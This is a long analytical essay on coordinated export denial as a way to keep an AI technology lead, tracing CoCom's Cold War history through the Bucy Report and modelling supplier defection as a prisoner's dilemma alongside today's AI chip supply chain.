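# Can a democratic coalition sustain a technology lead in AI through coordinated denial?

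## Coordinated denial and the temptation to sell

Coordinated denial is an agreement among several supplier countries to withhold a technology from a named rival. The longest-running case dates from the Cold War. From 1950 to 1994 the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan kept strategic technology from the communist states through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, an informal body that met in Paris. In a second case, now in progress, the United States has restricted a growing range of technology sales to China since 2018. Since 2022 its main concern has been compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. Specialised chips in data centres supply that power, and the United States depends on the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan for much of what goes into making them.

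The military reasoning has changed little since the Cold War. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) traced the export controls of that period to a NATO decision in the early 1950s to rely on better technology instead of matching the Warsaw Pact in troops and conventional weapons. That decision gave NATO a reason to stop the other side from buying the technology.

### What counts as denial

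*'Economic Warfare' and 'Strategic Goods'* (Førland, 1991) argues that the CoCom embargo, though often classed as an economic sanction, aimed to weaken Soviet military capability and never to coerce Soviet leaders into different conduct. A sanction works if the target gives in, and the senders can then lift it. Under a policy of denial, suppliers have to keep refusing to sell for as long as the rivalry lasts, and they win no concessions along the way to show the firms that lost sales.

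Denial is also narrower than a general trade embargo. Mastanduno (1985), in *Strategies of Economic Containment*, distinguished a strategic embargo, which withholds goods of military value, from economic warfare, which tries to stunt the rival's whole economy. His example was the basic integrated circuit. The CIA believed in 1982 that the Soviet Union could make enough of these for its armed forces but not for its whole economy. A country running a strategic embargo would therefore sell the circuits, while one waging economic warfare would refuse. Even a strategic embargo would withhold the know-how for making circuits if Soviet engineers could use it to build more advanced ones. Strategic embargoes tend to widen. In both world wars, Førland notes, attempts to single out strategic goods ended in an embargo on almost everything, because few commodities are irrelevant to war.

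Much of the difficulty comes from dual-use items. EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, the European Union's summary of its law, defines these as items, including software and technology, that can serve both civil and military purposes. The EU's list includes nuclear materials, lasers, computers and telecommunications equipment. AI chips clearly fit the definition, since a bank and an army can run their software on the same processor. Civilian demand makes the chips worth selling and gives the seller a respectable reason to sell them.

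Refusing to sell achieves little if the target can buy an equivalent item from a supplier outside the agreement. This is called foreign availability, and American law has a formal test for it. Under the *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, an item must come from a non-US source, be obtainable in fact, be of comparable quality, and exist in large enough quantity to make the American control ineffective. The last two conditions matter most, because they rule out slower chips and small smuggled shipments. The test also counts what the rival makes at home, which is a different problem for a coalition because diplomacy can recruit an outside supplier but not the rival's own factories. If the president keeps a control in spite of foreign availability, the rules require the president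 to negotiate with the governments of the supplying countries to end that availability.

When negotiation fails, a powerful member can turn to extraterritorial controls, which restrict sales that foreign firms make from foreign soil. The main American instrument is the foreign direct product rule. Items "made using U.S. technology" abroad may still fall under US export regulations, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Direct Product Rules*. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, found no meaningful equivalent to the rule in any allied country. *Out of Control*, a law-journal comment, argues that the rule's expansion puts it increasingly in tension with international law.

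### Two measures of a lead

A coalition can lead a rival in time or in quantity. The lag is how much later the rival reaches the same level of a technology. The difference in quantity is how much more of the technology the coalition has at a given moment.

If a stock grows at a steady rate, the ratio between leader and rival can be converted into a lag in years. When the leader's stock multiplies by *g* each year and is *r* times the rival's, the rival has what the leader had log *r* / log *g* years ago. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, a tenfold shortage of compute is a lag of about 1.9 years. If growth slowed to 1.5 times a year, the same shortage would be a lag of 5.7 years. A large ratio can therefore mean a short lag, but the lag lengthens if the whole field slows down.

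The measures can also diverge, because a rival may use its resources more efficiently. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, an industry survey by the research firm Rhodium Group, reports that American AI firms outspent Chinese ones on data centres by about ten to one in 2025, up from five to one in 2022 and 2023. Yet it also reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by only three to fourteen months since 2023. Which gap matters depends on the use. A rival that is only months behind can soon copy a capability, but running it across an economy or an army takes a lot of computing power.

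### The suppliers' problem

Suppose two countries, A and B, can each make something a rival wants. If both refuse to sell, each gets 4, because it gives up the sales but keeps the security benefit of denial. If both sell, each gets 3, because it gains a share of the trade but loses the security benefit. If only one sells, it gets 5 because it takes the whole order, and the other gets 0 because it loses both the customer and the security benefit. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

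| | B abstains | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| A abstains | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A sells | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

If B abstains, A gets 4 by abstaining and 5 by selling. If B sells, A gets 0 by abstaining and 3 by selling. Selling is better for A in either case, and B has the same payoffs, so both sell and get 3, although each would have got 4 if both had abstained. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Talking does not solve it because, as *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs* points out, neither player can rely on the other's promise to cooperate. The payoffs are different for a government that feels bound by its word.

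*Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) recounts a real example of the right-hand column. The Japanese manufacturer Toshiba turned down Soviet requests for advanced milling machines, then reconsidered after learning that French firms were already selling similar equipment. Defection, a sale that the agreement was meant to prevent, does not have to involve smuggling. The National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* observed that CoCom governments interpreted the same technical limits differently, so one member might approve goods another would have refused. When it was unclear whether a control applied, American firms tended to decline the order or ask for permission, while foreign firms were more likely to ship.

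A fine of more than 1 for selling reduces the payoff from selling alone to less than 4, so A prefers to abstain if it expects B to abstain. A side payment of more than 1 for abstaining has the same effect. But if A expects B to sell, a fine of 2 still leaves A with 1 from selling and 0 from abstaining, so A will sell. Only a fine or payment above 3 makes abstaining better for A whatever B does. If the amount is between 1 and 3, the agreement holds while each expects the other to abstain, but a rumour that one of them will sell can end it.

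Somebody also has to fund the side payment, and an equal partner would not. If A paid B more than 1 out of its 4, it would have less than the 3 it gets when everybody sells. The payer has to be a country that cares about denial more than the others do, which in both historical cases points to the United States. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, makes this argument about chips, saying that the controls fall unevenly on allied economies and that Washington has to offset the costs if it wants the cooperation to last.

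Repeated dealing can deter cheating as a fine would. Suppose A and B face the same choice every year, and each abstains until the other sells, after which both sell every year. A cheat gains 1 in the first year (5 instead of 4) and loses 1 in every year after that (3 instead of 4). If each year counts for a fraction *d* of the one before, the later losses add up to *d*/(1 − *d*), which exceeds the gain once *d* is above one half, a fairly lenient condition. The condition is stricter when cheating is hard to detect. If a secret sale stays hidden for two years, *d* has to exceed about 0.71. Besides patience, *d* reflects how long suppliers expect the agreement to last, so it falls when, for instance, they expect the rival to make the item itself soon.

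The equal payoffs are the least realistic part of the example. Lind and Mastanduno judge that the United States has more at stake than its partners in the security contest with China, while Europe and East Asia have more at stake in the trade. If a partner values complete denial at 2 instead of 4, it prefers the outcome in which everybody sells. The threat that others will start selling then no longer deters it, and repeating the game no longer helps. It will refrain from selling only if it receives a payment, or faces a penalty, of more than 3. Much of the argument over the present coalition is about which of the two values better describes the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

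The number of players also matters. In *Multilateral Arms Races*, a study of the three-player version of the dilemma, Zagare found that adding even a third state makes restraint many times harder, though it can survive if a subset of the players collectively gains from it. This is one reason it is so important that several steps of the AI supply chain have very few players.

### Who holds each step of the AI supply chain

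Lithography machines print circuit patterns on chips. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) and is needed for cutting-edge AI chips. Manufacturers still use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines for many advanced chips. China has neither an EUV supplier nor secure access to DUV machines, and Liu (2026) wrote in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* that its chipmakers could go only so far with older equipment. American and Japanese firms such as KLA and Tokyo Electron make other equipment for the same factories. ASML has a financial reason to keep selling to China, which it expects to provide about 20 percent of its sales in 2026, as Zhang (2026) reported in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* in China's state-run *Global Times*.

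Taiwan makes most of the processors. *AI chip supply chain constraints*, by the research group Epoch AI, puts the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's share of the world's most advanced chip production at about 90 percent. Some of that production has begun moving to the United States, where TSMC's expansion started operating in 2025. China's most advanced production, by the chipmaker SMIC together with Huawei, is at the 7-nanometre generation. By Rhodium Group's count, TSMC's capacity in newer generations alone is more than eleven times SMIC and Huawei's 7-nanometre capacity.

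AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that moves data fast enough to keep the processor busy. TSMC packages the memory and processor together. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, have roughly 85 percent of the HBM market, and the American firm Micron has the rest. China's CXMT was aiming to mass-produce one generation of HBM in 2026 but had not yet proved that it could. There is little spare supply. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that four American chip designers took nearly all the world's HBM in the second half of 2025.

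American companies dominate AI chip design. Nvidia's designs account for over 60 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* projects that Huawei, the main Chinese designer, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

The finished chips go into data centres, and most of those are American as well. Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, counting the chips China makes itself. If American capacity grew at the world rate of 3.3 times a year, China would be about twenty months behind. Chinese developers also rent computing power abroad, however, so the location of the chips doesn't show who uses them.

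Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, come at the end of the chain. American companies built every model that has advanced the frontier since 2023, and they keep the weights of their best ones on their own servers. Chinese developers mostly publish theirs, and in 2025 Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, the main public library of models. Weights are files, so a single leak can permanently undo denial. A rival can also get part of the benefit without the weights through distillation, or training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one.

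This chain favours the coalition more than the two-country example did. A and B made the same thing, so one seller was enough to defeat the denial, but ASML, TSMC and SK Hynix make different things that are all needed for a chip, so one firm's refusal can be enough to hold back production. Rhodium Group argues that even if China's output of processors meets the most optimistic forecast, the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) will limit how many finished AI chips it can build. If only one country can supply a step, no other country can take the sales it gives up, and a modest payment or penalty may keep it from selling. However, a country that sells finished chips to the rival undoes the restraint of all the countries upstream, because a finished chip contains the work of every step. China can also withhold refined materials, as it is the leading refiner of 19 out of 20 critical strategic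 materials.

Whether a democratic coalition can sustain a lead through coordinated denial depends on three questions that can be answered only from the record. Does the coalition hold together once its members see what they are giving up and what their competitors are selling? Does denial put the rival further behind, in years or in quantity, than it would have been anyway? And is the gap worth the lost sales, retaliation and quarrels among allies?

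## 1949–1979: How CoCom made its lists and granted exceptions

The United States began restricting trade with the Soviet bloc before it had any partners. In December 1947 the National Security Council decided to control exports of goods that were scarce at home or would add to the bloc's military strength, and in March 1948 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for exports to Europe. Congress renewed the controls in the Export Control Act of 1949. According to the National Academies, Congress wanted to avoid repeating the mistakes of the years before the Second World War, when the United States had helped supply its future enemies.

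American controls could do little while Western European firms sold the same goods. The CFEP Drafting Group's *The Consultative Group* (1955), a secret US staff study, describes how Washington recruited the other suppliers. From August 1948 the officials who ran Marshall Plan aid approached European governments one at a time. Early in 1949 Britain and France drew up a joint list of restricted goods, based on the American lists but much shorter. By mid-1949 American officials had concluded that separate talks would not be enough. In October the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands and Belgium met informally in Paris and formed a Consultative Group. In January 1950 the group agreed to set up a permanent working committee, CoCom, which first met in February.

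Luxembourg was also a founding member. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined in early 1950, Portugal in 1952, and Greece, Turkey and Japan in 1953. Washington was reluctant to admit Japan as a full partner. Jacqueline McGlade, in Eloranta and Ojala's *East-West Trade and the Cold War* (2005), found that Denmark, Belgium and France had been pressing for Japan's full admission since 1951, as part of a wider European effort to dilute American dominance. Japan soon sided with the Scandinavians against heavy restrictions. Sweden, Switzerland, Austria and Finland stayed out to protect their neutrality. Sweden and Switzerland made some of the listed goods, and they cooperated informally but somewhat unpredictably.

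### An agreement without a treaty

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which did research for the US Congress, doubted in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979) that anyone had ever put the CoCom agreement in writing. Members had no legal duty to attend or to follow the committee's decisions. The CIA's *COCOM Book Cable*, a short briefing note, called the arrangement a "gentleman's agreement" with no standing in international law.

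The lack of a treaty suited the European governments. Ratifying one would have meant defending the embargo in parliaments where it had little support. In Italy, the Communist Party was winning almost a third of the vote in the 1970s. Some governments also doubted that their own laws allowed the controls. West German officials told OTA that CoCom would probably collapse if anyone tried to make it a formal organisation, because other members, notably France, would refuse to acknowledge it in public.

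French officials claimed that the public did not know France belonged to CoCom. *The East-West Trade Policies of America's CoCom Allies*, another chapter of the OTA study, records that CoCom worked from an annex of the US embassy in Paris and was not listed in the city's telephone directory, by name or by street. France first published a list of controlled exports on 31 December 1961, and OTA could not find out how French exporters had known before then which goods needed a licence.

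Secrecy kept the embargo out of domestic politics, but it also makes the record hard to judge. Governments treated evidence of other members' violations as highly sensitive and handled it privately, so much of the surviving information about cheating consists of claims by competitors.

### American aid and the Battle Act

In the early years the United States had an obvious means of persuasion. OTA compared American economic and military aid to Western Europe with Western Europe's trade, exports plus imports, with Eastern Europe (in billions of dollars):

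| Year | US aid | Trade with Eastern Europe |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 6.3 | 1.8 |
| 1950 | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| 1951 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| 1952 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 1953 | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| 1954 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| 1955 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

In the example of two suppliers, only a large penalty would deter a country that expected the other to sell. Losing American aid was a large enough penalty in 1949, when the aid was worth more than three times Western Europe's whole trade with the East and the embargo covered only part of that trade. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. Aid had also gone from almost entirely economic to about three-quarters military, and withholding military aid would have weakened the defences that the embargo was meant to support.

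The Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act of 1951, usually called the Battle Act, required the president to stop aid to any country that shipped embargoed goods to the communist bloc, but no president ever did. The Act allowed aid to continue if stopping it would clearly damage American security, and CoCom's approval of a sale as an exception gave the president grounds to claim that it would. Washington therefore had a reason to approve some sales it disliked, since refusing might have forced it to choose between punishing an ally and ignoring its own law.

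OTA pointed out that the absence of penalties doesn't mean every ally followed the rules. Publicity may have discouraged some violations instead. The administration had to report to Congress on how it applied the Act, in documents such as the Foreign Operations Administration's *East-West Trade Trends*, which covered the second half of 1953. A government that made an embargoed sale could expect the product, the buyer's country and the value to be published.

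Historians disagree about how much American pressure achieved. In their introduction, Eloranta and Ojala contrast Gunnar Adler-Karlsson's older view, that Western Europe gave in because it depended on the United States for its defence, with later work by Alan Dobson, Ian Jackson and Tor Egil Førland, who credit Britain and France in particular with moderating the controls. The timing favours the later historians. The allies obtained their biggest cut in the lists in 1954, when American aid was still larger than their Eastern trade. Aid also cannot explain why they stayed in CoCom for decades after most of it had ended. According to the secret American study of 1955, the other governments cooperated because they broadly shared the American aim, some of them reluctantly.

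### How the lists worked

The Consultative Group, a body of ministers or their representatives, was supposed to settle policy, but it soon stopped meeting. That work passed to CoCom, where mid-level diplomats and technical specialists met in continuous session. They kept three lists. The munitions list covered military items, and the atomic energy list covered reactors, their components and sources of fissionable material. Members seldom argued about these. Most disputes concerned the industrial list, which contained dual-use items such as jet engines, air traffic control equipment and computers.

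The industrial list had three grades:

- **List I** was the embargo. Members agreed not to sell these items to communist countries unless CoCom granted an exception.
- **List II** set quotas, in money or in units. A member could sell up to the quota and needed an exception to sell more.
- **List III** required surveillance. A member could sell the item but had to keep track of how the buyer used it and report the sale to CoCom.

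CoCom's lists were secret, but anyone could work them out from published sources. Several members published national lists that were almost identical, and the American one marked the items that the United States controlled alone, so removing those items left CoCom's list.

CoCom reviewed its lists every few years. For the 1979 review, governments submitted proposals to add or delete items at least four months before the start. Other members could then make counterproposals, but only on items already raised. A first round of talks produced a draft. If all the governments accepted it, the new list took effect after 60 days. Two governments that wanted to change an item could reopen it in a second round. According to the CIA, the committee had to consider whether the Soviet Union could make each item and what military use the item might have.

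Every CoCom decision had to be unanimous. Lewis (1990), a US Army officer, noted in *COCOM* that this applied to removing items from the list as well as adding them. A single government could therefore block either change. The rule helped the United States preserve existing controls, but meant it had to persuade every other member to accept new ones. In the early 1950s American diplomats would approach reluctant governments separately, sometimes at the highest level, until only one still objected and had to face all the others. The CFEP Drafting Group reported that this had often but not always worked. It also thought CoCom could not exist without the unanimity rule, because the rule protected each member's sovereignty, including that of the United States.

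An entry could also become stricter without anyone amending it. If the list barred computers above a certain speed, ordinary office machines would eventually pass that speed, and the embargo would cover products that nobody had thought strategic when the members set the limit. Unless all the members agreed to raise the limit, exporters had to ask for exceptions.

The number of embargoed items rose and fell with the Cold War. OTA estimates that there were 86 in November 1949 and 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. The count fell to 170 in August 1954 and 118 in July 1958, then rose to 161 by 1965 and stood at 149 in March 1976. The earliest figures are uncertain, since McGlade counts 144 items in January 1950. The number of items is also a poor measure of strictness, because one entry might cover a single chemical and another a whole class of computers. By the 1970s, reviews of the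 list mostly updated technical descriptions.

The 1954 revision substantially relaxed the controls. Members cut the embargo list by about a third, the items under quota from about 90 to 20, and those under surveillance from about 100 to 60. Before the cuts, the three grades together had about 450 entries, which McGlade says had come to include Chinese hog bristles and the plastic Bakelite. The governments now expected a long period of tension rather than an imminent war, and European factories had surpluses to sell. The governments also argued that a shorter list with simpler definitions would be easier to enforce.

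Member governments alone enforced the controls. CoCom had no inspectors and no penalties, and the CIA thought its greatest weakness was that it relied on exporters to report their own sales to their governments, and on those governments to submit them to the committee. The members did agree on paperwork to stop goods from leaking through third countries. For example, before a British firm shipped a listed machine to Italy, the Italian government would certify that its own export controls would cover the machine, and it would later confirm delivery.

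Once the machine had arrived in Italy, Italy alone decided where it could go next. Galeev and Sastry note in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that only the United States controlled the re-export of its goods from other members. Penalties also varied by country. Japanese law allowed prison sentences of up to three years, but the minimum fine in 1979 was 300,000 yen, about $1,500. The law did not cover the foreign subsidiaries of Japanese companies.

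### The China embargo and the 1957 break

The coalition first openly gave way over China. In late 1952, with Chinese troops fighting United Nations forces in Korea, the members set up a separate China Committee, ChinCom. Its permanent members were the United States, Britain, France, Canada and Japan, and its embargo was stricter than the one on the Soviet Union. Officials called the gap the "China differential", as does Marks (2023) in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*. According to Galeev and Sastry, CoCom was for a long competition with another great power, while ChinCom was largely a punishment for the war in Korea.

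The Korean armistice of 1953 removed much of the justification for the punishment. The CFEP Drafting Group said other governments held back from demanding relaxation only because of the war in Indochina, a dispute over prisoners and the crisis over Taiwan, and warned in 1955 that they would press for it as soon as those tensions eased.

The differential also stopped fewer goods than it appeared to, because after the 1954 cuts Western European firms could sell many more goods to Eastern Europe, and some of these went on to China. European firms thus gained sales that Japan had to refuse, although Japan was much closer to China and had traded with it for generations. The American study found that Japan kept to the agreed policy but used every exception and loophole to trade with China.

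In May 1957 Britain announced that it would stop applying stricter export controls to China than to the Soviet Union. Other members followed within months, and ChinCom stopped operating as a separate body. The United States kept its own much tighter embargo.

Britain had said openly that it would no longer observe a control the United States wanted to keep, and nothing in CoCom could stop it. Under the unanimity rule, no member could end an existing control alone, but the rule worked only as long as each member chose to respect it. The break did not spread to the controls on the Soviet Union. The members abandoned the part of the embargo for which they saw no lasting military reason and kept the rest for another 37 years.

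Washington met the same resistance in 1962, when it tried to stop exports of large-diameter steel pipe for the Friendship pipeline, which would carry Soviet oil to Eastern Europe. It knew Britain would block the proposal in CoCom, so it went to NATO instead. West Germany, the ally most dependent on American protection, made its companies cancel signed contracts. Britain ignored the NATO decision, Italy also sold pipe, and Japan was not in NATO. OTA concluded that the embargo delayed the pipeline by only a year and led the Soviet Union to expand its own pipe production. Many Europeans suspected that the embargo's real purpose was to protect American oil companies from cheap Soviet oil. OTA thought this suspicion might be quite unfounded, but it was still damaging relations in the 1970s.

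### From a firm's request to a verdict

A firm that wanted to sell an item on the embargo list needed an exception, a one-time permission from all CoCom members. For example, a West German manufacturer that agreed in the late 1970s to sell an embargoed computer to a Soviet research institute would have needed one. *The East-West Trade Policies of America's CoCom Allies* describes the German part of the process, and OTA's chapter on CoCom describes the rest.

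The manufacturer applied to the federal trade office in Frankfurt, with a signed statement from the institute about how it would use the machine. The Soviet Academy of Sciences signed one when it bought a Siemens computer. The office decided 30 to 40 percent of applications itself, usually within about three weeks. It sent the rest to the Economics Ministry, which consulted the foreign and defence ministries on whether the case had to go to CoCom. The ministries considered the machine's possible military uses, the buyer, and whether a firm in another country had already sold communist states something similar. German law favoured the exporter at this stage, because the government had to grant the licence unless it could show a real danger to national security, and a firm could sue over a refusal.

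If the ministries supported the sale, the German delegate in Paris submitted it to the other members, whose representatives met once a week to consider such requests. Each representative sent the papers to their own government. In Washington, the papers went to the State Department, which chaired a working group with officials from Defense, Commerce, Energy and the Treasury, advised by the CIA. If the group disagreed, the case went up to deputy assistant secretaries and then to assistant secretaries. CoCom's rules called for an answer within 18 days, with an automatic extension of two weeks and further extensions of a week at a time if the requesting country allowed them.

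If no member objected, Bonn could issue the licence. The CoCom stage took about three months for a German case. If the computer contained American parts that required a US re-export licence, it could take up to two years.

Permission to export a computer could come with conditions. *Technology and East-West Trade*, the full OTA study, describes a rule in force since 1976 that gave the Western supplier's staff the right to visit the installation during working hours, or whenever the computer was running, and to see evidence that the buyer was using it as agreed. The inspectors therefore worked for the company that had sold the computer and might hope to make another sale.

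### What the members approved

Approvals grew quickly during détente, the easing of East–West tension in the 1970s. OTA put the value of approved exceptions at $11 million in 1967, $62 million in 1970, $124 million in 1972 and $214 million in 1977. These are current dollars, so inflation accounts for some of the rise, but nowhere near all of it. Refusals were rare:

| Year | Approved | Refused | Withdrawn | Pending | Total |
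|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,243 | 12 | 16 | 109 | 1,380 |
| 1975 | 1,646 | 22 | 36 | 94 | 1,798 |
| 1976 | 884 | 36 | 36 | 101 | 1,057 |
| 1977 | 836 | 31 | 44 | 176 | 1,087 |

CoCom's refusal rate of between 1 and 3.5 percent covers only the sales that a national government was already willing to defend. It understates the embargo's effect, because governments and firms dropped many doubtful sales before they reached CoCom in Paris. British officials encouraged companies to consult them before applying, so the outcome was usually certain by the time they applied. Japanese companies briefed their trade ministry before they began negotiating with a Soviet buyer, and the Soviet side tended not to pursue deals that it expected Tokyo to refuse. A French computer executive said that firms had learned to write applications that were almost sure to pass.

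Counting cases also gives a small sale the same weight as a large one. The 36 requests withdrawn in 1976 were worth $187 million, more than the $162 million that CoCom approved that year. Together, withdrawals and refusals made up nearly half the value of all requests submitted. That share was only about 9 percent the next year, so 1976 may have been unusual. Still, a few big projects could fail without adding much to the number of refusals.

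The United States objected in 30 of the 31 cases refused in 1977, but it was also the largest applicant. American exporters accounted for 432 of the 884 approvals in 1976 and 358 of the 836 in 1977, although their share by value in 1977 was only about a quarter. The Europeans called this hypocrisy. OTA instead pointed to computers, which were the largest category of exceptions and made up 63 percent of the total value in 1977. The United States was the preferred or only supplier of many models, and because it led in the most tightly controlled product, it would need to request exceptions more often.

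Both the Europeans' complaint and OTA's explanation can be right. American dominance in computers made it possible to control them, but also meant American firms had the most to gain from exceptions. Every approval for an American computer made it harder to persuade French or German officials that their own country's machines were too dangerous to sell.

A government that lost the argument could still declare a "national interest" exception and go ahead. A State Department official told OTA that members had done this only about 12 times in 30 years. More often they kept a difficult case away from the committee, either by deciding that it did not need approval or by raising it directly with other heads of government, as Britain did when it first proposed to sell Harrier jets to China. The small number of formal overrides is therefore weak evidence that members obeyed the committee, although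 it suggests that they cared about not being seen to defy one another.

### American delay

Members complained more about waiting for the United States than about its refusals. The General Accounting Office, the US Congress's auditor, examined 76 exception requests that reached Washington in 1977. It found that the United States reserved its opinion on more cases than other members did, and for longer. The American delegates in Paris often could not explain why, and some officials who handled the requests did not know CoCom had deadlines.

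The evidence suggests that American reviews of sales were slow because officials were overworked. Some foreign officials and businessmen believed that the Americans were holding up sales to give their own companies time to compete, but American exporters suffered from the same delays. According to *Technology and East-West Trade*, 1,988 American licence applications took longer than the legal limit of 90 days in 1978, nearly twice as many as the year before. The State Department office concerned had five employees for 2,500 cases. At the Pentagon, three or four specialists handled 2,200 cases in 1975 while also preparing positions for CoCom.

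When the Pentagon began to assume that it had no objection unless a technical expert raised one in time, the average time for a case fell from 29 days to 12. If the delays had been a deliberate policy of obstruction, a change in office procedure probably wouldn't have shortened them so easily, though this doesn't rule out a commercial motive in particular cases.

The cause of the delay made little difference to an exporter. A Soviet buyer comparing two offers could see that one would take three months and the other perhaps two years. American companies reported that Eastern customers had begun to approach them less often.

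### Four contested sales

The best-known lost sale was a computer for TASS, the Soviet news agency. In July 1978 President Carter refused the American company Sperry-Univac a licence to supply it, in protest at the trials of Soviet dissidents. The West German and British governments discouraged their own firms from bidding, although the West German government had no legal power to deny an export licence for such a reason. A group of French companies won the $20 million contract with an Iris 80 computer made by CII-Honeywell Bull. Carter reversed his decision in April 1979, after the contract had been awarded.

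Two of the possible suppliers stood aside for the United States, but TASS still got a computer. The case was an unusually poor test of solidarity because Carter's objection concerned human rights, not military risk. France opposed using exports in this way and had never agreed to do so. The reversal led many Europeans to suspect that Washington had held up the sale until other bidders lost interest and then tried to return the business to Sperry-Univac. American officials replied that the Europeans were happy to criticise American strictness while taking the orders that American firms lost because of it.

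In the second case, which bore more directly on CoCom's purpose, a French firm sold semiconductor technology to Poland. OTA thought the sale had probably already helped the Soviet Union make semiconductors. American controls would have prevented the sale. American businessmen often cited it as proof that the French applied the rules loosely, though OTA warned that most such allegations rested on anecdotes or circumstantial evidence. The effect on Soviet industry was the same whether France broke an agreed rule or interpreted it more loosely than Washington would have. Know-how was particularly hard to control. Several allied governments said they had no legal authority over it unless it came as part of a machine.

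The United States also made a contested sale. In 1972 it licensed the export of the Centalign-B, a precision grinding machine made by the Bryant Chucking Grinder Company of Vermont, and the Soviet Union eventually imported 164 of them. The machines helped to make miniature ball bearings, which missile guidance systems required. *Exporting U.S. Technology*, a column on the website of the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly, presented the sale as a gift to the Soviet missile programme. The link between the machines and missile guidance is plausible, but the column is a partisan source, and we can't infer from the number of machines how much more accurate Soviet missiles became. The sale is still evidence against the view that the United States was strict and its allies lax, because in the early 1970s Washington also wanted trade with the East and was willing to take risks to get it.

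In the fourth case the pressure worked. West Germany's Kraftwerk Union planned to build a $600 million nuclear power station at Kaliningrad, which the Soviet Union would have paid for in electricity. In January 1975 the United States and Britain objected in CoCom, saying that the Soviet Union had never accepted international inspections of its nuclear plants. West Germany answered that the Soviets already had nuclear power technology. But West German reactors ran on enriched uranium from the United States, and the government feared that Washington might cut it off.

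Bonn dropped the project in March 1976 and officially blamed a disagreement over electricity for West Berlin. German officials later gave OTA conflicting accounts of whether CoCom had eventually approved it. Some suspected Washington of protecting the American reactor builder Westinghouse, which was reportedly interested in the same contract.

### What the other members wanted

The three governments that OTA studied most closely on CoCom all wanted the committee to survive, and none objected to an embargo on weapons. They disagreed with Washington about how far to extend the embargo to civilian goods, and with one another about what was wrong with the committee.

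West German officials considered CoCom necessary, partly because they thought it kept the Japanese careful about sales to distant Eastern Europe. They accepted the principle of joint control but objected to unpredictable American re-export licences and to a list that took too little account of what Eastern European industry could already make. Communist countries accounted for just under 6 percent of West Germany's foreign trade, but they bought about a third of its machine-tool exports, and the government claimed that Eastern trade supported 300,000 jobs.

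The French were more hostile to CoCom in public than in practice. One official involved with it called it a useful brake on technology transfer. Others saw a Cold War relic that spent too long on technical details, and preferred general guidelines that each country could apply for itself. They also suspected other members of using the committee to slow competitors. They said a government might block a Japanese product as too advanced, then drop its objection once its own industry could make the same thing. One spokesman told OTA that "CoCom doesn't matter" when a country's real interests were at stake.

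Japan complained least. Its government copied the CoCom list into its own regulations with few additions, and neither parliament nor the press debated the controls. Membership also helped Japan diplomatically. Japan wanted good relations with both the Soviet Union and China, and CoCom gave it a polite reason to refuse either country's requests for ships or aircraft with military uses.

German and French officials also agreed that companies policed one another, because a firm had every reason to report a rival it suspected of an illegal sale, and no firm wanted to create a future competitor by selling its best technology. OTA was not convinced that this self-interest always protected even the companies, let alone national security. The officials further agreed that China must not receive better treatment than the Soviet Union. CoCom's members had dropped their stricter embargo on China two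 decades earlier. Washington was now moving closer to Beijing, and the Germans feared that a new differential in China's favour could break up CoCom.

OTA also asked what would happen if CoCom disappeared. The usual answer in Europe and Japan was that little would change, and that governments would keep their own controls on arms and relax those on dual-use goods. Exporters doubted that they would sell much more, because the Soviet Union and its allies had little hard currency and few products that Western customers wanted. If they were right, the members were giving up less trade than the length of the lists suggested, which helps explain how an agreement without penalties lasted 30 years. OTA published these findings in November 1979, a month before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

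## 1979–1988: Afghanistan, the gas pipeline and the Toshiba–Kongsberg sale

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended détente, but the Pentagon had begun rethinking what to withhold almost four years earlier. In February 1976 a task force under J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, delivered the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), known as the Bucy Report. The task force, which drew on executives from the aircraft, jet-engine, instrument and semiconductor industries, concluded that officials were spending most of their time on the wrong exports. Those officials reviewed products one by one, but a country became stronger mainly by learning how to design and manufacture them. Selling a country a working jet-engine factory, with training for the staff, matters more than selling it an engine, because the country can then make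 its own engines and the seller can't take that ability back.

The task force ranked 17 ways of transferring technology. Complete factories and licences with extensive teaching came at the top. Sales of products without detailed maintenance data came near the bottom, along with brochures and trade exhibits. The members thought that taking a product apart rarely revealed how its maker currently produced it. They wanted to concentrate controls on detailed manufacturing instructions, products that came with sophisticated technical guidance, and "keystone" equipment, the one special machine that completes a production line when all the others are easy to get. Computer-controlled machine tools were often keystone equipment.

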